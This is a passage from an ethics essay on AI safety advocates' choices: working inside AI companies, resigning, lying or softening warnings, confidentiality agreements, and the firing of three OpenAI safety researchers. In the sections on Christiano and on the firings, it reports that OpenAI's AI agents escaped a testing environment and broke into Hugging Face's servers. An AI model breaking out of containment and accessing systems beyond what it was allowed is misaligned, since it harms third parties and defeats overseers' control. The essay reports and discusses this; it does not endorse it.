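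Sætra and his co-authors think an insider can persuade powerful people directly and without confrontation. They also mention the "parasite", who uses the company's resources while trying to give nothing back. But the company may display its critics as proof that it welcomes criticism, and insiders tend to drift towards small technical problems that it is happy for them to solve. Sætra and his co-authors also make a roughly Kantian argument that if every ethicist allied with the companies, the companies would gain power and legitimacy, and nobody would be left to challenge them. *Have we already lost?* describes something similar in AI safety, where Anthropic has hired so many people that, in the writer's view, the community barely exists outside it.

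Independence is hard to achieve too. Universities and research institutes often take money from the same companies, and an ethicist who accepts no support from anyone may have no influence at all. Sætra and his co-authors suggest that anyone with ties to a company imagine reporting its harmful conduct, first internally and then in public, and ask whether the company would resist, ignore or punish them. If they find that they could not speak freely, the alliance has already made them less useful.

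The dilemma is sharper in AI safety than in the cases they discuss. Someone can study Facebook's effects without working at Facebook, but nobody outside a leading AI company can change how it trains its next model. Insiders therefore have more to offer. The companies are also building the technology that advocates fear, so an alliance that strengthens the companies does more harm.

### Carlsmith's defence of joining

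Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent nearly seven years studying AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is probably the fullest defence of such a move that an insider has published, and much of it reads like a case against the company. Carlsmith gives AI a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and he thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or contributing to it. He also thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose this risk on everyone, and that no developer, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He says the best available plan is to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem for us.

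He joined to help write the document that describes the character Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to have, which he thought his background suited him to do. He also wanted to learn how the companies really work after years of writing about them from a distance. He considers Anthropic good for the world on balance, because a leading company can study dangerous behaviour in its own models, set an example for the industry and support regulation with unusual credibility. He isn't sure of this, but says it wouldn't settle whether he should work there, because a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm overall. He grants that a new employee normally strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so someone who relies on this exception has to show that her own work has the opposite effect.

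Carlsmith responds in advance to several objections to working at Anthropic. He agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and could otherwise publish what he liked, including about AI, as long as he spoke for himself. He tried to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and could bear a fall in the value of his Anthropic shares. He accepts that the job may change his views and won't promise otherwise, since some of the changes might be improvements. He says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on the objection that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI.

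He also wrote down what would make him leave. If he found that he could no longer write publicly in the way he wanted, that would be a strong reason to go. If he came to think that joining had been a mistake, he hoped to admit it and quit. But he expected that if he left, it would most likely be for more valuable work elsewhere. The condition about writing is a good one because he can tell when it has been met. The condition about having made a mistake is much weaker, because people seldom notice when they should conclude that they were wrong, and he admits that his surroundings may distort his judgement. He does not name any act by Anthropic that would make him resign, such as releasing a model that had failed its safety tests.

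One commenter said the essay fully justifies not working at Anthropic and then concludes the opposite, and accused Carlsmith of convoluted reasoning. Another replied that he had weighed the arguments differently. The critic's better point was that Carlsmith compared joining with not joining and neglected a third option, opposing the company. The critic argued that he could have lobbied for an international treaty and that an academic audience would have listened to him. Carlsmith says he compared other jobs but chose not to publish the details, and he argues that companies can promote restraint. But the objection is fair, because readers can't check the value of what he gave up.

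Someone else asked whether investors would replace Amodei if Anthropic decided to drop out of the race, as Carlsmith thinks it may one day have to. Another person replied that, as far as they knew, a trust controlled three of the five board seats in late 2024, but that a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the arrangement. Carlsmith distrusts any hope that depends on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. That is a large concession, since some of the good actions he lists in the company's favour, such as supporting a pause, would cost it a great deal.

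### "Full responsibility"

*Claude's Constitution*, the document that Carlsmith went to work on, appeared in 2026. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write on the company's behalf that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic is betting that it is better to take part than to abstain, so it works in a "nonideal environment" of competition, limited time and immature science. The company states, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless," and apologises to Claude, in case Claude can suffer, for any harm it is causing unnecessarily.

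Companies seldom write like this about their main product, and the passage echoes both Weber and Walzer. Anthropic says publicly that the situation is bad and that it is acting in it anyway, so citizens can judge the bet for themselves. It doesn't blame the world for its choices, as Weber's syndicalist would. It has also taken some steps that look like repair, such as promising to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the models it releases and to interview models before retiring them.

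But Walzer asks for more than an admission. He wants other people to set a definite penalty for a definite wrong. Anthropic names no wrong in the passage. Elsewhere in the document it calls its strategy a "calculated bet" and denies that the strategy involves a contradiction, and people who lose a calculated bet regret the result without having wronged anyone. The apology applies only if Claude can suffer, and only to unnecessary harm. Anthropic addresses it to Claude and not to the human beings who share the risk, although the same passage mentions doing right by "the rest of the world". The apology includes no penalty, and only Anthropic decides whether the company has lived up to it.

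In 2024 California tried to create an authority that could punish AI developers. This weakens the objection that it is unfair to expect a company to invent one when Walzer found none for politicians. The bill would have given "full responsibility" a definite meaning by letting the state act against a careless developer, but Anthropic asked legislators to weaken that part. Anthropic later told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it also endorsed SB 53. Still, it has so far met only the easier half of Walzer's demand, because it took full responsibility in a document it can rewrite while arguing for less responsibility in a law it can't. It could go further by stating which outcomes would show that its bet had failed and letting outsiders judge whether they had occurred.

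### Christiano, Ngo and the OpenAI board

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced Paul Christiano's appointment to its board in September 2026. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, but he also joined the Foundation's safety and security committee, which has real authority on paper. OpenAI told California's attorney general that the committee can demand safety measures, including a halt to a model's release.

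In a public statement explaining his decision, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and warned that these were rough personal estimates. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce the danger significantly if it slowed down when necessary, shared evidence about its risks and helped to build common standards. He said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised its safety practices, and asked people to judge every developer by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

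The best argument for his choice is that somebody will sit on the committee, and few people understand the technical questions as well as he does. A member without that understanding may be unable to tell a good safety case from a bad one. A director's job, unlike an employee's, is to oversee the managers. He says he owns no OpenAI equity, and his independence is part of what he brings to the job.

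Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, was "sad and disappointed" by the news. He argued that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to act with less integrity, often because they feared its executives. He had looked for any critical comments about OpenAI from Christiano's first period there and found none. In his history of the field, *What just happened?*, he argues that alignment researchers did much to advance AI capabilities over the past decade, and he counts Christiano's earlier work among the contributions. He thinks people who warn about AI have followed "clever arguments about the benefits of being proximate to power" and have become a useful shield for the companies. He expected that Christiano would mainly help OpenAI deflect criticism unless he committed to openness and showed he was willing to lose the post for it. Ngo gave up his membership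 of the Constellation offices, where many of Christiano's allies work.

Ngo goes too far when he says that Christiano expressed only excitement about OpenAI, since Christiano plainly stated that the company isn't on track. But Ngo's underlying complaint still holds. Christiano criticised OpenAI as one member of an industry and did not discuss anything in particular it had done, although its models had broken out of a test environment that summer and gained access to real computer systems. Ngo also accused OpenAI of hiding details of earlier breakouts from outside investigators. A director may have good reasons to raise such matters privately first, but the public can't tell whether a director is fighting in private or has given up, which is why Ngo asks for commitments.

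Ngo's argument is also incomplete, because he doesn't show that outside criticism would do more good than serving on such boards. If everyone with Christiano's views refused to serve, the seats would go to people who worry less. Ngo does say that finding an alternative is the community's job, and that people who can't find one should "go sit on a beach somewhere" rather than continue to contribute. That advice only makes sense if the insiders do net harm, which is what he and Christiano disagree about.

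The committee's record could make the dispute easier to settle. If it delays a release or publishes an unwelcome finding while Christiano is a member, that would support his position, while several years without visible resistance would support Ngo's. Even a strong committee may act too late, though, because a dangerous model could cause harm during training or internal use, before there is a release to stop.

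### If someone else would do it anyway

Nearly every defence of working at an AI company depends at some point on the claim that the work would happen anyway. Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, and that the only viable justification is that someone else would otherwise build it. Anthropic's bet on developing AI itself starts from the premise that powerful AI "is coming regardless".

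The argument for staying at an AI company can look very strong to an individual employee. A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, which urges employees to quit, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at over 50% but still thinks they should stay, because whoever replaces a worried researcher will be almost as good at making AI more powerful and will care far less about the danger. If the replacement would do 95% as much of the dangerous work, the researcher adds only the remaining 5% by staying, and the company keeps someone who may later support a pause.

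The same arithmetic can also be an argument against her working there. If she is a safety researcher and her replacement would do 95% as much good, her presence adds little good either, and she should look for work that nobody else would do. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* makes a related point, that one more researcher inside is unlikely to improve the odds much. The 95% figure also depends on an endless supply of replacements. Leading AI researchers are scarce, which is why companies pay them so much. If a hundred of them left, the firm could not replace them with equally good researchers without hiring some from its rivals.

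Even perfect replaceability would not remove her complicity. Lepora and Goodin count contributions that are only potentially causal, and being replaceable makes a contribution less central but doesn't eliminate it. Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more zealous man will take it. Williams thought that a theory on which George should obviously accept overlooks each person's special responsibility for their own actions. Weber would insist that George also answer for what the other man does. These views are compatible, since George may refuse the job as long as he accepts some responsibility for the other man's work.

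Companies face a different problem, because each one's excuse depends partly on the others. Suppose two companies would both prefer that neither builds superintelligence, but each will build it if it expects the other to. Then each can truthfully say that superintelligence is coming anyway, because the other is ready to build it. Carlsmith replies that some developers would keep going whatever their rivals did, so a company that stopped would not get the rest to stop. That may be true of some competitors, but a leading company also spurs others on by showing them what is possible. *A frontier AI company should shut down* concedes that one company's exit probably wouldn't produce a coordinated slowdown or good laws, but argues that it would still be better than racing ahead with a little safety research on the side.

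Someone who justifies building a dangerous thing by arguing that others would build it anyway should at least want a rule that stops everyone, herself included, and should say so loudly and often. Carlsmith meets this standard, at least in his stated views, since he supports enforced limits on all developers. An executive fails to meet it if he says in interviews that the race leaves him no choice while his lobbyists oppose binding limits on that race.

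### Staying, quitting and quitting publicly

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him the next day and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Such a bill takes more than a day to prepare, so the resignation probably drew attention to the proposal rather than prompting it.

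Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. Giving up those shares made it harder to dismiss his warning as an advertisement for a powerful product. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he didn't call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate to the pressure it was under, and he believed that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

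By contrast, when an Anthropic safety lead named Sharma resigned earlier, warning of a world in peril, PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the announcement for its vagueness. Someone who leaves publicly gets one chance to be heard, and wastes it if readers can't tell what the company did or what readers should want from it.

An employee who quits quietly stops contributing to the company's work but achieves little else. She keeps her reputation in the industry and perhaps her friends there, but nobody learns why she left, and the company can replace her with someone less worried. She may be right to go quietly if she only wants to stop taking part. Under the ethic of responsibility, she would also have to count the missed chance to warn others among the results of her choice.

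The best recent example of staying comes from the same episode. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. According to Fortune (2026), he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Because he still worked there, readers could not attribute his statements to a grudge. But he replied only after a colleague resigned, and some outsiders were not reassured. The computer scientist Cal Newport found such responses more shocking than the resignation, and his *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treats them as an admission of intolerable conduct. Someone who keeps working for a company after saying it may kill everyone owes people an explanation that they can test.

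Some advocates recommend a middle course, in which employees stay but refuse to do work they think harmful, and leave it to the company to fire them. A company might hesitate to make a martyr of a respected researcher, and her colleagues would see her refusal every day. Ngo doubts this would work, because outsiders can easily confirm a resignation but can't tell whether an employee is really refusing or has found a comfortable reason to stay. She also still draws a large salary, which weakens her credibility, and the company can give her harmless work instead. His objections are strong if she refuses privately, but weaker if she announces which project she has refused and why, because the company must then change the project, answer her or dismiss her publicly.

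Which of these is right depends on what a person can still do in her position. A researcher who can delay a dangerous release has a reason to stay. An engineer on the training team lacks that reason, and because his work contributes directly to the danger and he has no say over its use, he has the stronger reason to leave by Lepora and Goodin's factors. *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* says both should quit because nobody who works at a leading AI company can resist its influence. That is too sweeping, since Coxon worked at two of them and resisted their influence enough to leave. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and the people with the most power to stop a release have usually stayed much longer.

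## Deception: lying, softening and staying silent about AI risk

AI safety advocates, whether they work inside a company or outside it, have to decide how much of what they believe to tell other people. Few set out to lie. More often they pick a milder phrase, raise a worry that sounds more respectable than extinction, or keep quiet for fear of losing a job or a second meeting.

### From lying to silence

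Suppose an adviser believes there is a 30% chance that AI will cause human extinction. A senator who might sponsor a safety bill asks her how likely she thinks it is. If she says 5%, she lies, because she says something she believes is false to make him believe it. If she replies that the median answer from AI researchers in a 2023 survey was 5%, and lets him assume she agrees, she misleads him with a true statement. She softens her view if she says only that the risk "deserves attention". She stays silent if she changes the subject, or if he never asks and she never brings it up.

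Lying is usually the worst of these and silence the least bad. The senator can defend himself against the survey answer by asking whether it is her own estimate, but if she is willing to lie, further questions will only get him more lies. If she uses a vague phrase, he can at least tell that she hasn't given a number. Silence normally needs no excuse, because nobody has to tell everyone everything she thinks.

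There are exceptions. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues that misleading people is generally no better than lying to them, and the adviser who quotes the survey wants the senator to end up with the same false belief that a lie would give him. Silence can be worse than either when someone has a right to know. A tester who is paid by a government to look for dangers and leaves one out of his report does more wrong than a dinner guest who understates her estimate by ten points. Softening is the hardest to judge because it depends on what the listener ends up believing. An adviser who starts with the parts of the bill that the senator already likes, and gives her own number when he asks, has not deceived him.

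### Plato, Machiavelli and Sidgwick

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes that the rulers of an ideal city tell its people a "noble lie": that all citizens are siblings born from the earth, and that a god mixed gold, silver, or iron and bronze into their souls, which determines who rules, who fights and who works. The story is meant to make people care for the city and accept their place in it. Socrates compares falsehood to a drug that only doctors should handle, and says a private citizen who lies to the rulers does wrong, like a patient who lies to his doctor. So Plato's argument doesn't justify an adviser who lies to a senator. An advocate who sees herself as the doctor has to assume that she knows far better than the people she deceives, which is hard to defend when experts' estimates of AI risk range from effectively zero to 99%.

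Machiavelli argues in *The Prince* that a ruler should not keep a promise that has come to harm him, because other people are bad and would not keep theirs. Applied to AI policy, the argument is that company lobbyists shade the truth, so advocates who refuse to do it will lose. But a prince caught lying still has an army, and a lobbyist caught lying still represents a company with money to spend and jobs to offer. An advocate advising a senator has little to offer except her credibility, so being caught would damage her more.

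Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, gave the most careful defence in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He held that an act may be right if done secretly even though it would be wrong to recommend it openly, because open recommendation would lead many people to do it badly. He saw that this doctrine would also do harm if it spread, and concluded that it should stay comparatively secret. Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. Sidgwick's position is consistent, but it gives everyone else a reason to distrust utilitarians, since one who promises never to lie for the greater good may be following his advice. AI safety advocates would find the doctrine especially hard to keep secret, because many are known to sympathise with consequentialism and they argue about tactics on public forums.

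### Bok's test of publicity

Sissela Bok takes the opposite view in *Lying* (1978). She thinks anyone tempted to lie should first look for an honest alternative, then weigh the reasons on both sides, including how the lie looks to the person deceived, and finally ask whether they could defend the practice to a public of reasonable people. Conscience alone isn't enough, because liars overrate the good their lies will do and underrate the chance of getting caught.

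One of her examples is Lyndon Johnson's 1964 election campaign. He presented himself as the candidate of peace while his administration was considering a wider war in Vietnam, which denied voters the chance to consent to that war or refuse it. He may well have thought that his opponent was more dangerous. By contrast, a society can openly debate whether police should use unmarked cars to catch speeding drivers. Drivers can know about the policy and accept it, and it still works.

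The adviser's policy would be something like "AI advisers will understate the danger to legislators when they think this will help". No legislator would accept this, and it would stop working as soon as one heard of it. Legislators could accept the policy "Advisers will begin with worries that a legislator shares, and will give their own view when asked", and it would still work if it were public. Bok's test separates tact from deceit fairly well.

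The adviser might object that reasonable people would approve of her lie if they understood how dangerous AI is. That may be true, but if she can convince them of the danger, she doesn't need to lie, and if she can't, she has no right to count on their approval.

### What the lie costs, and to whom

The numbers in this example are invented. The lie would gain one unit of progress, because the senator will sponsor the bill if he thinks the adviser is a moderate. He has a 20% chance of finding out, perhaps from an old email. If he did, the adviser would lose two units and other advocates would lose ten, because the senator and his colleagues would stop believing any of them.

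- Gain minus her own expected cost: 1 − (0.2 × 2) = 0.6
- Gain minus the whole expected cost: 1 − (0.2 × 12) = −1.4

Her own expected loss is 0.4, so the lie looks worth telling. The expected loss to the whole cause is 2.4, more than twice the gain. She could make this mistake without being selfish, because she can easily imagine her own embarrassment, while the other losses fall on people she may never meet, who will not learn why a senator's office stopped returning their calls. On these figures, the lie benefits her on average if the chance of exposure is below 50%, but it harms the cause on average if that chance is above about 8%. Between those two thresholds, she will want to tell a lie that other advocates would oppose.

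She could answer that she is a good liar and that the chance of exposure is only 5%. The expected loss to the cause would then be 0.6, and the lie would do more good than harm overall. If the risk of exposure were the only objection to lying, she would only need to lie more carefully.

But the lie is wrong even if nobody discovers it. The senator has to decide how much of his limited influence to use on the bill, and a 5% risk may justify much less effort than a 30% risk. He might trade away its strictest provisions for a highway in his state and never know what he gave up. His voters chose him to make that decision, and the adviser has partly made it for him. She has also lost a chance to be corrected. If her 30% estimate is too high, a sceptical senator might have sent her to someone who could show her why.

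By the four-part test, she doesn't even have dirty hands, because she had an acceptable alternative. She could have said that her own estimate was 30%, that many experts would put it much lower, and that the bill makes sense even at 5%. All of that is true, and the last point might have persuaded him. If some other lie were necessary and justified, the moral remainder would include a duty to tell the person the truth once it was safe.

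### Soares's argument for speaking plainly

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the most prominent recent argument against softening in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. It was published in 2025, shortly before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares thinks many people in AI policy are too cowardly in what they say. He defines cowardice as leaving out the real worry, so one can be courageous and still polite. He also says that listeners notice when speakers are ashamed of a belief, and will then treat it as shameful too.

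He describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he was far more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and thought it could start within three years.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives further reasons not to talk about worries such as deepfakes or bioterrorism instead. Arguments that the speaker considers secondary tend not to quite make sense, and people notice. The remedies also differ, since a law against deepfakes would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. There may also be too little time to persuade people in stages.

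His main evidence is the response to the book, which does not soften its message. He approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This surprised him, and it suggests that people are no longer ridiculed for talking bluntly about extinction. But endorsing a book is a much smaller commitment than voting for a law. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public.

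Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047, the California AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, to state openly that AI threatens extinction. One drafter, a friend of his, took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong, since a slightly more diluted bill might have become law. Soares pointed instead to national politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance, who talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary growing industry. He thinks they never understood that anyone feared extinction, and that a bill requiring annual safety reports looks "fishy" if its supporters think everyone may die. He admits that he and his friend each read the evidence as support for what they already believed. The endorsements later shook the friend's view a little, but the friend pointed out that even if courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

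One commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* asked who would have switched from opposing SB 1047 to supporting it if it had been stricter, since the companies and investors that lobbied against it surely would not have. The commenter thought politicians had become more receptive mainly because AI had improved. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, aimed squarely at the risk of extinction. He recalled saying at the time that such a bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he allowed that this memory might be hindsight. He did not claim that speaking plainly would have won the vote on SB 1047.

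Another reader, who put the risk closer to 25%, could not honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop", because a badly planned stop might make things worse. This is a fair limit on Soares's advice, since people with mixed views become less honest if they imitate his certainty.

An organiser at the campaign group PauseAI supported him from experience. The organiser had expected people who joined over other issues to eventually worry about extinction. But when PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, nobody responded, and media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The organiser now wants the group to lead with extinction in everything it does. This is only one group's experience, but it is evidence against the common assumption that indirect appeals at least win support more easily.

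The adviser should not say 5%, with or without this evidence. The evidence is relevant to choices between honest options, such as which subject to raise first, and on those Soares has made a reasonable case that advocates are too timid.

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) preceded his essay and was harsher. It criticised people who privately want AI progress to stop but argue in public for something milder because they think a stop is infeasible. These people avoided outright lies and told themselves they were being tactical. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding one's beliefs is still lying if it predictably leaves others with false ones. That stretches the word, but the accusation is right about any advocate who lets a minister wrongly believe she wants only a modest safety standard. It is wrong about an advocate who would stop AI if the whole world agreed but, since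 it doesn't, sincerely prefers the modest standard. She can avoid the accusation by telling the minister both things.

### Honesty for people who care about results

Hoffman observes in *Taking integrity literally* that simple consequentialist reasoning often seems to recommend tricking people for the greater good. Some consequentialists who shaped the AI safety movement have tried to avoid that conclusion without giving up consequentialism.

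In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that evolution gave people brains that are good at finding noble reasons for grabbing power and breaking rules. A revolutionary who says he should rule for the good of the tribe usually believes it, and usually ends up benefiting himself. Yudkowsky calls this running on corrupted hardware. When a person concludes that cheating would be best for everyone, that is only weak evidence that it would be, because people so often reach that conclusion when it is false. A consequentialist who knows this about herself should therefore refuse to cheat even when cheating seems to have better results.

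This resembles Hare's view that people should value simple moral rules more than calculation would justify. But Hare lets them calculate when the rules conflict, which is when Yudkowsky thinks they should trust their calculations least. The adviser who puts the chance of exposure at 5% is making the kind of calculation Yudkowsky distrusts. Yudkowsky's argument explains less well why lying is wrong, since he faults the liar's judgement and says little about the person she deceives.

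Christiano (2016), in *Integrity for consequentialists*, proposed a more exact rule. He picks the option whose consequences he likes best, but pretends that his choice will show everyone what kind of person he is. If he considers breaking a promise, he also counts the downside of the other person having known all along that he would break it, in which case they might never have relied on him.

Applying the rule to the adviser in effect raises the chance of exposure from 20% to 100%, however well she lies. The loss becomes 12 units, and the gain disappears because a senator who knew what kind of person she was would not believe her 5%. The rule still allows some deception, such as lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, because little harm would follow if everyone knew she would do that.

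Bok's test usually gives the same answers as Christiano's rule, but for a different reason. She asks whether the people affected could accept the practice, while he considers the bad consequences of their knowing about it. If deceiving a powerless group would have no bad consequences even after its members found out, Bok's test would still forbid it, but Christiano's rule would not.

*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* raises the further doubt that people may remain suspicious of someone who keeps to Christiano's rule only because of its good effects, since she might drop it if the effects changed. People have more trust in someone who abhors lying than in someone who merely wants to avoid a reputation for it. The paper proposes becoming a person who would not lie even when lying would have better consequences. This would bring consequentialists close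 in practice to threshold deontology, and they could no longer check case by case whether honesty was doing more good than lying.

### The FTX fraud

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, owing its customers about $8 billion. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, spend customers' deposits while FTX assured them the money was safe. In 2023 a New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He denied meaning to steal anything.

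Bankman-Fried was a well-known supporter of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and his foundation made large grants for AI safety. He followed a path called earning to give. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, told Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* that some people can do more good by earning a lot and donating it than by working for a charity. MacAskill thinks this path is best only for a minority, who should probably give away at least half their income.

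Either honesty rule would have condemned the fraud. If customers had known that Bankman-Fried was the kind of person who would lend out their deposits, they would not have deposited anything. A founder who believes the world will be better off if he secretly borrows other people's money is also a textbook case of corrupted hardware. But whether better ethics would have stopped him depends on his motives, which people disagree about.

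Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Sam Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian who thought attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism did not work. If that explains the fraud, he had considered and rejected the kind of rule that Yudkowsky and Christiano defend, and the result is strong evidence in its favour. But after the collapse, Bankman-Fried told a Vox reporter in messages that a lot of his talk about ethics had been a front. In that case he was an ordinary fraudster who only professed a philosophy, and no rule for sincere consequentialists would have made any difference. He may instead have been careless, kept terrible accounts, and begun to lie only when the money was gone. A rule to apply when weighing options would then have been little use to him, because he never stopped to weigh them. Mounk worries about a less dramatic failure,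 in which a young idealist spends years among rich people and comes to want what they want.

Because of this dispute, FTX is a poor test of consequentialism, but it is a much clearer example of harm to other people. Effective altruists who knew nothing about the fraud lost their reputation for good judgement, AI safety groups lost grants they were counting on, and some charities later repaid money to the bankruptcy estate.

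### Promises not to criticise

Silence raises different problems, partly because employees have often promised it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, refused, though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to shares, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

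The next month more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that they asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". OpenAI had just set up a safety committee, but VentureBeat noted that many of the committee's members already sat on the company's board. In a letter to OpenAI, U.S. senators pointed out that the company required its suppliers to have non-retaliation policies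 and channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI had them itself.

Some secrecy is easy to defend. An employee who publishes a security flaw may help criminals, and any company could openly forbid its staff to do so. A promise not to criticise the company is harder to defend, and a promise to conceal that promise fails Bok's test because making it public would reveal what it is meant to hide.

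Under Christiano's rule, a former employee's silence about OpenAI misleads nobody if everyone knows she has agreed not to criticise it. People will ignore both her silence and her praise. The harm comes when they think she is free to speak and take her silence for approval. So an insider who can't talk about her employer should at least say that she can't, but OpenAI's agreement prohibited even that disclosure.

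Confidentiality is still a promise, and breaking it to warn the public can dirty a person's hands. The signatories' condition that other processes must have failed closely matches the requirement that there be no acceptable alternative. The condition is sensible if the internal process is genuine, but someone who can complain only to the executives who made the decision she objects to has arguably already met it.

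### Ngo on fear

Many people keep quiet without having promised anything. Ngo admits that at OpenAI he often made excuses for behaviour that contradicted the company's stated goal of making advanced AI go well for humanity, and he blames much of his conduct there on fear of its executives. He says that others hid the company's misconduct because they feared the non-disparagement agreements. He also says that when the board tried to fire Altman in 2023, several senior safety researchers pushed for his return because they were scared of losing influence.

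Ngo thinks people who avoid conflict in this way don't end up with less of it. He compares them to someone who forgot to do something they promised their partner and can't face admitting it. The evening passes pleasantly, but the argument is worse when it comes. An insider who says nothing about a small breach of policy finds it harder to object to a larger one, because she will have to explain her earlier silence.

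His account of his own motives is fairly trustworthy because it makes him look bad, but he is less reliable about other people's. Someone who wanted Altman back may have honestly believed that the company would collapse without him. But fear and strategy are hard to tell apart, even in oneself. If an employee thinks she is staying silent to protect her influence but can't name an occasion on which she plans to use it, she is probably just afraid.

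### Three researchers fired in October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR for an independent audit. In September a letter from the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports that OpenAI might have limited that audit. By 1 October the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

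OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini about a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not say what they were. It insisted that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

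The researchers disputed this in a four-page letter on 8 October. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said it had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. All three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They feared the company might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

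Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. Each researcher has an interest in giving a flattering version, and OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss personnel files. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule against people it already wanted to get rid of. Wang's claim about the email is the easiest to check, because the IT department should have a record of her request.

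The effect on the remaining staff depends much less on OpenAI's motives. They know that a colleague whose job was to talk to METR lost that job, and that he says it was because of how he talked to METR. They don't know what he did wrong. OpenAI could tell them which rule each of the three broke without revealing the information involved. Until it does, a cautious employee will probably tell outside evaluators less than the rules allow.

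## Power: gaining it for safety, and by what authority

Honest advice achieves little when the people who receive it can ignore it or fire the adviser. Some AI safety advocates have therefore concluded that they, or people who share their fears, need to make the decisions.

### Whether wanting power is wrong

Weber defined politics as the pursuit of a share of power, and anyone who wants safety tests to become law wants some power over AI companies. An advocate who refuses all power leaves the decisions to people with fewer scruples, and under the ethic of responsibility she is accountable for that too. Wanting power for a cause is therefore not wrong in itself, but much depends on how free other people remain to refuse what the powerful person wants, or to undo it later.

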